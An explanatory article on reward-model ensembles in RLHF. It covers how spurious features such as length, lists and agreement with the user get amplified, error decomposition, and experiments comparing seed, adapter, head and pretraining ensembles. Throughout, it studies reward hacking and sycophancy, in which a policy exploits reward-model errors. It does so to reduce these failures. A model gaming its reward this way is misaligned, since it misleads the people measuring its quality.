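# Ensembles for reducing reliance on spurious features in reward models

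## Reward models, spurious features and the shift that training causes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons and then use it in place of human judges, because a language model in training produces far more text than people could read. The best-known procedure that does this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can also learn to reward features that merely accompanied good answers in its training data, such as length, list formatting or agreement with the user. One proposed remedy is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several different reward models and uses their scores together, so that a mistake in one counts for less. Whether this works depends on how such features come to affect the scores, and on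 what happens to the features once a language model learns to score highly.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person preferred. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model already fine-tuned on example answers, keep its body, and attach a small output layer that produces the score r(x, y) for a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

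P(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. That makes it harder to combine several models later. The labels don't record why the person chose a response, so any property that helps to predict the choice can gain weight in the score, whether or not it was the reason.

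### Searching for high scores

The language model whose outputs the reward model scores is the policy. The simplest way to improve it is best-of-n: sample n responses, score them all, keep the highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights so that it produces high-scoring responses directly. The usual objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy, starting policy)

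The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. If the new policy gives only responses that together made up one tenth of the old probability, and keeps their relative probabilities the same, its KL is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, the standard formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 nats at n = 64; *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this as an upper bound.

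Optimising too hard against a reward model can make responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell as KL grew. For best-of-n it followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of KL and α and β are fitted constants. The fall is due to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of improving its responses.

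The KL penalty limits the damage but does not repair the reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted much like early stopping, because the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. KL is also a crude measure of danger, since changes unrelated to reward can produce a large KL, and a targeted change that adds little KL can alter behaviour a great deal.

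Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the comparisons supports only about 0.7 nats more. Their law closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, but it addresses limited information, with labels that are at worst noisy. It does not address consistent bias in the labels, which more comparisons of the same kind do not remove.

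### A small lean towards longer summaries

Suppose a policy summarises forum posts, and raters want summaries that are accurate and cover the main points. Summaries that cover more tend to be a little longer, so the preferred summary in a pair is, on average, slightly longer than the rejected one. Length is then a spurious feature because it predicts preference in the training data but is not what makes a summary good. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it when the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. This definition is relative to a particular distribution of responses, so the same feature can be spurious on one set of responses and relevant on another.

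Length is not clearly a spurious feature. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Some reward for length may therefore be deserved, but it matters how much the reward model gives.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose the starting policy writes summaries whose lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 30 words and a standard deviation of 6, and the reward model has learned a bonus of 0.02 per word. If two summaries are otherwise equal but one is ten words longer, the longer one wins 55% of the time. Across random pairs of otherwise equal summaries, the longer one wins about 53% of the time and the preferred summary is longer by an average of 0.7 words, differences small enough that few people inspecting the data would worry.

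When we train a policy against this score, the exact solution of the objective above multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If length is independent of everything else in the score, this shifts the average length by 0.02 × 36 / λ words, where 36 is the variance of length. This shift is almost exactly the gap in the training data divided by λ.

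| KL coefficient λ | Average length after training | KL spent on length | Share of original summaries at least that long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 words | 0.007 nats | 45% |
| 0.1 | 37 words | 0.7 nats | 12% |
| 0.05 | 44 words | 2.9 nats | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 66 words | 18 nats | about one in a billion |

At λ = 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues use in one of their training runs, a gap of under one word grows to 36 words. Only the ratio of the reward's scale to λ matters, so the figure does not carry over directly to other reward models. Best-of-n increases length less in this example. If the rest of the score varies with a standard deviation of 1, selection mostly depends on that, and the summaries gain less than two words. If only length varied in the score, best-of-64 would also reach 44 words.

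Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. For any property g of responses, KL-penalised training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / E[e^(r/λ)]

with both terms taken under the starting policy. Under weak optimisation this is close to Cov(g, r)/λ. A property grows more common if high-scoring responses have it more often than others do, whatever the reason. Their analysis assumes unlimited comparison data, so the effect does not come from small samples.

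Real summarisers behave like the one in the table. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, yet RLHF doubled the length of the outputs. In a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after RLHF. Lists were about equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in that data, so counting them would not have revealed the problem.

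### Why the inputs move

The last column of the table shows the second half of the problem. A reward model is trained on summaries of around 30 words, which provide good evidence that people like 35 words a little better than 30 but no evidence about 66. A rater might well find a 66-word summary tiresome, but the reward model still extrapolates the bonus for length, and training moves the policy to lengths where the extrapolated reward is high.

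A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later scores. It usually comes from a change in the world, such as a hospital buying a new scanner. In RLHF the optimisation causes it, because raising the score makes some responses more common, including those that score well because of the reward model's errors. A reward model can therefore pass every test on held-out comparisons and still fail in use. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between the distribution on which developers audit a reward model and the one that the optimised policy produces. The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, the comparisons often come from another model's responses, so even the starting point may differ somewhat from the training data.

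### What the labels can and cannot settle

If the more accurate summary in every training pair is also the longer one, accuracy and length are completely correlated. A model that scores length then fits the labels as well as one that scores accuracy, and no amount of such data can separate the two. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the background gets every training label right, and it fails only on images such as a cow in the desert. The correlations in preference data are mostly incomplete, meaning that some labelled examples do separate the features. For example, a few short, accurate summaries are preferred to long, less accurate ones, and a model that relied on length alone would get those pairs wrong.

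Complete correlation is an extreme case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently elsewhere, and which one the developer gets depends on something as arbitrary as the random seed. Reward model training is underspecified in this sense. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on the summary comparisons. At the largest size, held-out accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two of these models from separate pretraining runs ranked different summaries first among 16 candidates more than half the time, and disagreement grew as RLHF went on.

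D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call structural failure, in which the spurious feature improves predictions on the training distribution. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relies on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that fits such data as well as possible will use the marks, so retraining with a new seed does not fix the problem.

This distinction is probably the most important one in the section for ensembles, because an ensemble can reduce errors that its models don't share. Underspecification produces models that err differently, whereas a structural failure makes them err alike. An incomplete correlation can lead to either. When accuracy is near 71%, much of the variation in the labels remains unexplained, so a feature that predicts only 53% of choices may still help every model a little.

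### How strong the biases are in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. To measure agreement with the user, they kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With this change, the reward models favored the wrong suggestion in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases, and the top-ranked model did so in 30.8%.

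The test for length used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). The oldest model performed at chance when comparing the concise correct answer with the incorrect one, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

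The length errors went in different directions across the five models, but all five favored responses that agreed with the user's mistake. Averaging the models might therefore cancel some of the length bias but could only dilute the agreement bias.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that when only one of two responses in a common training set used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In pairs rewritten to differ mainly in format, reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time. People who judged the rewritten pairs favoured structure about as often as the models did, so the difference between the two percentages is weak evidence that the models amplified the preference. The average over all five features studied, which also included length, jargon, vagueness and flattery, is better evidence of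 amplification. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

### The hope behind an ensemble

If seeds and data quirks determine which spurious features a reward model relies on, then different reward models should rely on different ones, and a response that exploits one model should get an ordinary score from the rest. In the summary example, suppose one of three members gives a bonus of 0.02 per word, while the other two have no length bonus and have unrelated faults. Averaging cuts the bonus to a third, and at λ = 0.02 the policy drifts by 12 words instead of 36. Disagreement between members is also useful, because it flags as suspect any summary that one member rates far above the others.

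An ensemble helps only if its members have different faults. If all three had learned the same bonus, their average would include all of it, the policy would still drift by 36 words, and the members would not disagree in a way that revealed the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues reported that summaries doubled in length even when the policy was trained against an ensemble of five.

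## Which errors averaging removes and which it keeps

Averaging shrinks errors that differ between members but keeps errors they share, so an ensemble helps less when more of each member's error also appears in the others.

### Splitting a member's error in two

Fix a prompt and draw a response at random from the policy. Let q be its true quality and r_j its score from member j, with all members' scores on the same scale. The error e_j = r_j − q is positive for some responses and negative for others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write it as the sum of two parts:

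e_j = c + u_j

The shared part c is the same for all members. The private part u_j is specific to member j and independent of c and the other private parts. In the summary example, a length bonus that every member has learned is part of c, while a bonus for exclamation marks that only the third member has learned is part of u_3. A member may also score every response to one prompt too high by the same amount. Such an offset cannot change which response to that prompt scores highest, so Afrin and Shihab leave it out of e_j. Both parts of the error therefore average zero over the responses.

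Let s² be the variance of one member's error, so that s² = Var(c) + Var(u). The errors of two members have only c in common, so their covariance is Var(c) and their correlation, rho, is Var(c)/s². In other words, rho is the fraction of each member's error variance that comes from the shared part. The average of J members has an error of c plus the mean of the J private parts. Averaging J independent quantities divides their variance by J, but it does nothing to c, so

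Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J = s²(1/J + (J − 1)rho/J)

The last expression also holds when only some members share a fault, such as three out of five. It requires only that the members' errors have equal variance, with rho as the average correlation over all pairs. This average can be negative, in which case the members tend to err in opposite directions and their errors cancel more than independent errors would.

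Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective size of the ensemble, which is the number of members with uncorrelated errors that would do equally well:

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)rho)

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples that include several people from each household or village, whose answers are similar. With s² = 1, the formula gives the following values.

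| Members | Variance at rho = 0.6 | Effective size at rho = 0.6 | Variance at rho = 0.1 | Effective size at rho = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.28 | 3.57 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.61 | 0.145 | 6.90 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.10 | 10 |

Five members with rho = 0.6 have an effective size of about 1.5. As J grows, the effective size approaches 1/rho, so adding more members with rho = 0.6 can never raise it above 1.67. Two members with rho = 0.1 already exceed that limit. A developer with a few more training runs available should therefore usually use them to train members that differ more, rather than more members of the same kind.

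The column for rho = 0.6 may be the more realistic. In an audit of real reward models by Afrin and Shihab, four ensemble members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. However, the audit measured errors against another reward model, and that model's mistakes look like errors the members share.

### What the members' scores can reveal

A developer who doesn't know rho might hope to judge it from how much the members disagree. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement, D, as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The shared part moves every score by the same amount and so drops out of these distances. If the members also have the same offset for the prompt, the expected disagreement is

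E[D] = Var(u)(J − 1)/J = s²(1 − rho)(J − 1)/J

The expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to exactly s². For members of a given accuracy, any error that doesn't show up as disagreement therefore stays in the average. With five members and s² = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.32 at rho = 0.6 and 0.72 at rho = 0.1. The variance of the mean error is more than twice as high at rho = 0.6, where the members disagree less.

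Low disagreement among the members, as measured by D, does not show that their errors are small. High disagreement can also mislead. If one member scores every answer to a prompt two points higher than the others do, D rises but the ensemble's choice among the answers stays the same.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can identify a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. They take any property h that averages zero over the responses, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error. Each score is the sum of quality and error, plus any offset, so every score stays the same.

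Suppose h is a bonus of 0.02 for each word above the average length. All five members score length correctly if readers value extra words by exactly that amount, but they overrate long summaries if readers are indifferent to length. The scores are identical in both cases, so their average, minimum and disagreement are too. Complete correlation posed a similar problem for the training labels.

To tell the two worlds apart, the developer needs something from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements, problems with known answers, or a justified assumption about the form of the shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two outside evaluators with independent errors.

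### How search magnifies the remaining error

Variance describes a typical response, but best-of-n selects an extreme one from K candidates, and so favours overrated responses as well as good ones. The overstatement is the amount by which the ensemble's score for the selected response exceeds its true quality. Leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, Afrin and Shihab prove that

E[overstatement] ≤ sqrt(2v ln K)

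where v is the variance of the mean error. The argument is short. The error of the selected response cannot exceed the largest error among the K candidates. If the mean error is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the largest of K such errors is on average at most sqrt(2v ln K). The same reasoning limits the quality lost by not selecting the best candidate to twice this amount.

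With s² = 1 and K = 64, the bound on overstatement is 2.9 for a single reward model, 2.4 for five members with rho = 0.6, and 1.5 for five members with rho = 0.1. Each bound grows with the square root of log K, so doubling the candidates to 128 raises it by only 8%. For the same reason, a modest reduction in v allows many more candidates for the same bound. With five members and rho = 0.6, the bound reaches the single model's value at K = 64 only after about 450 candidates. With rho = 0.1, it takes nearly 3 million.

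These are upper limits, and the typical overstatement is smaller. Suppose quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, and quality also has a variance of 1. The best of 64 candidates then has an expected quality of 2.34, and selecting by score gives the following results.

| Selection by | Quality of selected response | Overstatement | Bound on overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
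| One reward model | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.9 |
| Five members, rho = 0.6 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 2.4 |
| Five members, rho = 0.1 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 1.5 |

Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 settings of this kind with up to 32 candidates. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

The normal model probably overstates how much averaging helps. In it, drawing more candidates never makes the selected response worse on average, so it does not reproduce the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. That fall must have another cause, such as errors with heavier tails or errors that grow as responses move away from the training data.

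Averaging can fail to remove heavy-tailed errors, even when only one member of the ensemble makes them. Suppose one member of five adds 20 points to any response that contains a particular phrase, while responses otherwise differ by a point or two. The average still rises by 4 points, so a candidate with the phrase will usually win. Checking for disagreement among the members guards against this kind of error better than averaging does.

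Reinforcement learning makes the assumptions even less likely to hold, since the policy moves towards responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but the extension holds only if the ensemble's error still averages zero given that history. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition.

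### Training a policy on the average

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proves a theorem about the policy that results from training. It assumes that the n members are independent draws from a distribution of reward models, such as repeated training runs, and that all scores are bounded. Let R_n be the average of the n members and r̄ the average over the whole distribution. The theorem considers the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for each of these two rewards.

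As n grows, the expected true reward of the policy trained on R_n approaches that of the policy trained on r̄, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n. If the members are right on average, r̄ is the true reward and the policy approaches the ideal one. Otherwise, it approaches the policy that is optimal for r̄, which includes the members' common bias.

The rate comes from the private errors, because R_n differs from r̄ by the average of n independent errors, and the typical size of that average falls as 1/√n. The paper then shows that if two reward functions differ little on the starting policy's responses, the policies trained on them have similar true reward.

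In the summary example with λ = 0.05, suppose readers are indifferent to length and the members' bonuses per word vary around an average with a standard deviation of 0.02. If that average is zero, training on a single member typically makes summaries about 14 words too long or too short. The typical error falls to 6 words with five members and 3 with twenty. If the average is 0.02, larger ensembles more reliably produce summaries close to 14 words too long.

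Private errors are still worth reducing, because training magnifies them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that training on an imperfect reward multiplies each response's probability under the ideal policy by e^(error/λ), before rescaling. At λ = 0.02, an error of 0.1 makes a response 148 times as likely relative to a response without the error. If only one of five members has the error, averaging reduces the error to 0.02 and the factor to 2.7.

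The 1/√n rate doesn't determine how large the gap is to begin with. The paper's bound on the gap includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute score. With scores between −1 and 1, that is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. The gap in the length example is far smaller than this worst case, but when the KL penalty is weak, the theorem doesn't guarantee a usefully small gap for an ensemble of, say, five reward models.

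The paper includes no ensemble experiments. Its experiments compare training methods with the highest reward theoretically achievable at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to that limit, but three widely used training algorithms fell well short of it. The policies in the theorem may therefore differ from those developers get in practice.

Which errors are private depends on how the members were trained. If they differ only in their fine-tuning seed, any bias from the shared pretrained model or preference data is part of r̄, and adding more seeds does not reduce it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the reward hacks that persisted despite ensembling in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

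### When members rely on different spurious features

Research on image classification had already described how models that rely on different spurious features can correct one another's errors. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model relies on the animal's shape and the background, and another on its shape and fur.

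When both models score a photograph of a brown dog on grass, the first gives 0.4 to dog, 0.6 to cow and 0 to camel, and the second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Each model picks the wrong animal, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly picks dog. Averaging leaves the score for dog unchanged because both models use the evidence from shape, but it halves the effect of each misleading cue because only one model uses it.

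The same arithmetic applies to best-of-n, with three candidate responses in place of the three classes. It does not apply to a single pair, because if both members prefer the worse of two responses, so does their average. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not measure this benefit.

Lin and colleagues first noticed the effect in a method that averages the weights of an image model before and after fine-tuning. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models misclassified. Its mean accuracy across five shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 63.0%, compared with 58.1% for the model before fine-tuning and 53.8% after.

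To explain this, they analyse a setting in which every spurious feature matches the label perfectly in training. In new data, each spurious feature independently takes a random value with probability p. In one simulation with three classes and p = 0.9, each model used two reliable features and three spurious ones. A single model was right 87% of the time. Averaging two models raised this to 97% when they shared no features, and to 94% when they shared one reliable and one spurious feature.

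Lin and colleagues also trained small neural networks on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches added to each. In the training data, the colour of every patch always matched the digit. In the test data, each patch took a random colour with probability 0.8. Networks with different random starting weights relied on different patches, even though they had the same architecture and training data. In a second version, all 32 patches in an image had the same colour, so there was only one spurious feature to learn.

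| Networks in the ensemble | Accuracy with 32 spurious features | Accuracy with one spurious feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

Training the ensemble's networks from different random starting weights helped when the data contained many spurious features but made no difference when the data contained only one. Most of the gain came from the first four networks, as one would expect if the networks shared some of their errors.

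It isn't clear which column preference data resemble. They contain many spurious features, but length is easy to measure and helps to predict preference in many datasets, so most reward models may well learn it. The experiment is also an easier test than RLHF in one respect, because the patches changed colour at random, whereas a policy in training shifts its responses towards whatever the ensemble rewards.

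### Missing and reversed features

The benefit of averaging also depends on what happens to the spurious feature in the new data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard classifier, which tended to use spurious features, with a robust one, whose training discouraged their use. They first rescaled each model's confidence to match its accuracy on data like the training data, so that an overconfident model would not dominate the average. They then averaged the predicted probabilities.

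The spurious feature may be missing from the new data. For example, a classifier trained only on sloth bears and black bears may rely on the sloth bear's shaggy mane, which doesn't help it classify photographs of polar bears. In the idealised version of this case, the standard model gives every class the same score, so the ensemble gives the same answers as the robust model. If the feature is weaker than before but still correlates with the label in the same direction, both models provide useful evidence. Kumar and colleagues prove that in both cases the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model, assuming that the two models' outputs are independent given the true label.

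A reversed correlation is harder to handle. In one dataset, most landbirds in the training photographs appear against land and most waterbirds against water, and the test swaps the backgrounds. The standard model's predictions then pull the average toward the wrong answer. The ensemble's accuracy falls between its two members' accuracies, so using the robust model alone would be better.

The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. Across 11 natural shifts, such as new regions, new subcategories and new image styles, the ensembles averaged 74.5% accuracy on the shifted data, compared with 72.3% for the robust models and 65.2% for the standard ones. On three datasets with reversed correlations, the robust models averaged 83%, the standard models 61%, and the ensembles about 75%, a figure inferred from the paper's overall averages.

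Much of the gain on natural shifts seems to come simply from including a robust model. On six datasets, Kumar and colleagues also combined models of the same kind. Two standard models reached 68.8% accuracy on the shifted data, two robust models 76.2%, and one of each 76.5%. The mixed pair had a clearer advantage over the robust pair on data like the training data, scoring 91.8% against 89.7%. An ensemble of reward models that have all learned the same length bonus resembles the pair of standard models.

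Both kinds of shift can arise for a reward model. If all the candidate summaries are about equally long, a length bonus barely affects the choice among them. Once a policy has learned to pad its summaries, the longer ones are likely to be worse, and every ensemble member with the length bonus favours the wrong response. Training a policy on a reward with a length bonus pushes it towards the second case.

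## Building members from different seeds, data and pretraining runs

Whether all the members of an ensemble learn the same length bonus depends largely on how much of their training they share. A reward model depends on its pretraining run, its comparison data and its random seed, and a developer can vary each of these without changing the loss function. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that adding members does not remove a bias they all share, so the choice of what to vary also determines how much a larger ensemble can help.

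### What five members cost

The simplest members are complete reward models, each with its own copy of the network. Two other designs need fewer parameters because their members share most of the network. One attaches several output layers, or heads, to a single shared network. The other uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few parameters. Each member has its own B and A.

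*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives parameter counts for three types of ensemble. If the network has M parameters, each head has L and each adapter has A, then k separate models need k(M + L) parameters, k heads on one shared network need M + kL, and k adapters with their own heads on a shared network need M + kL + kA. The table applies these formulas to five members built on a network of 7 billion parameters.

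| What differs | Training needed | Parameters stored | Passes to score one response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning seed | 5 fine-tunings | 35 billion | 5 |
| Resampled comparisons | 5 fine-tunings | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA adapter | 5 adapters, sometimes after a shared fine-tuning | about 7.1 billion | 5 |
| Head | 1 fine-tuning | 7 billion | 1 |
| Pretraining run | 5 pretrainings, 5 fine-tunings | 35 billion | 5 |
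| Model family | 5 fine-tunings of existing models | about 35 billion | 5 |

Adapters save memory but little scoring time. Each one changes the activations from the early layers onwards, so the network has to process the response once for each member. Heads need a single pass because they differ only in the last step.

Pretraining takes by far the most computation. Suppose a developer has 90,000 comparisons of about 1,000 tokens each, or 90 million tokens. A pretraining run on 9 trillion tokens then takes about 100,000 times as much computation as one pass over the comparisons.

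### New seeds and resampled comparisons

To make a seed ensemble, a developer copies the pretrained network, adds a head with random weights, shuffles the comparisons and fine-tunes, then repeats this with another seed. The members can differ only in what the comparisons leave undetermined. If the labels provide little evidence about whether people prefer exclamation marks, for example, the random starting weights may determine whether a member rewards them.

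Resampling also gives each member different evidence. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability, so that every member learned from a random half of the data. Errors that rest on few examples can then differ between members. Suppose a phrase appears in one response in each of 20 pairs, and that response wins 12 times. About a quarter of the random halves will show no preference for the phrase. But if the longer summary wins 53% of 90,000 comparisons, it will win between 52.5% and 53.5% in nearly every random half, so all the members can learn to reward length.

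Gleave and Irving combined new heads with resampling and tested whether disagreement among the members was informative. They used Reddit summaries and language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the first test, they repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and requested a human label for the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

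That could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally useful. So in a second test, Gleave and Irving took their labels from a reward model trained on the full human dataset, which let them calculate each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. Resampling made no statistically significant difference. Members that shared most of their errors would produce these results.

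Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models instead. They tested only summarisation, and they thought that ensembles with thousands of members might still give usable estimates.

### Heads and adapters on one network

Heads on a shared network can differ even less. Head i scores a response as w_i · f(x, y), where f(x, y) is the list of features that the network computes and w_i is the head's weights. If the network stays fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in w_i. Heads that train for long enough on the same noisy comparisons therefore reach the same weights in every feature direction that varies within the training pairs, and keep their random initial differences only in the other directions. Length varies in almost every pair, so all the heads end up with the same length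 bonus. This argument is weaker if the network trains along with the heads, but every head still depends on the same features.

Even so, heads have sometimes done as well as separate models. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three separate reward models of that size. They trained policies against the lowest of the three scores and measured quality with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. The two ensembles reduced overoptimisation by similar amounts. The heads needed one pass over the data in total, while each separate model received three. The similar results may reflect the weakness of the separate models as much as the strength of the heads, since models that differ only in their seeds may also share most of their errors.

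Zhang and colleagues compared all three designs on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using three members per ensemble and GPT-4 as the judge. All the ensembles beat a single reward model. In best-of-n with up to 200 candidates, separate models and adapters did better than heads. Separate models needed too much memory for reinforcement learning, where adapters did best. On a benchmark of two-turn conversations, the policy trained with adapters averaged 4.35 (standard error 0.12) and the one trained with heads averaged 4.20 (standard error 0.10), so the difference could easily be chance.

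The adapters did not work well on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole network on one set of comparisons and then trained the adapters on another. All the adapters therefore inherit whatever the network learned in the first stage, including any tendency to score longer responses higher.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, also found that ordinary adapters were too similar. Each adapter starts with its B matrix set to zero, so it initially leaves the network unchanged, and training moves the adapter only a little. An ensemble of five adapters on Llama 2 7B reached 71.0% accuracy on held-out comparisons, against 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. But the adapters' disagreement rose quickly early in policy training, and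 after that it was little help in distinguishing good responses from those of an over-optimised policy.

Zhai and colleagues added a loss term that makes the adapters more diverse, and disagreement then grew more steadily. In their summarisation experiment, a policy trained on the members' average reward still over-optimised that reward. The over-optimisation stopped only when they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the reward.

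### Five pretraining runs compared

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the remedy that Gleave and Irving suggested. They pretrained T5, a family of language models from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each of the 15 models five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

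Two of the tasks, summarisation and assistant dialogue, were described earlier. The third was to make news summaries factually consistent, and its reward models learned from labelled examples to predict whether one text supports another. A pretrain ensemble combined five members from different pretraining runs, and a finetune ensemble combined five from the same run.

In all nine combinations of task and size, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy among the 25 models was 1.2 percentage points or less. Their differences appeared when they chose among many responses. With 64 candidate summaries, pairs of the largest models picked the same best summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

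Part of the overrating of the chosen summaries was specific to the model used to select them. With the largest models, a typical summary scored 0.67, and the best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model used to select it. That summary's average score was 2.63 under other models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 under models from different runs. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed roughly half as much overrating as also changing the pretraining run. At the smallest size, the share was only 27%. On the dialogue task, it rose similarly with model size, from 36% to 59%. New fine-tuning seeds may therefore become more useful as models grow, though three sizes are not much evidence. These figures don't capture errors common to all 25 models.

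Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger T5 reward model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this model scored the selected response higher than an ordinary one from the starting policy. The table gives results when the members' scores are averaged, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
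| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

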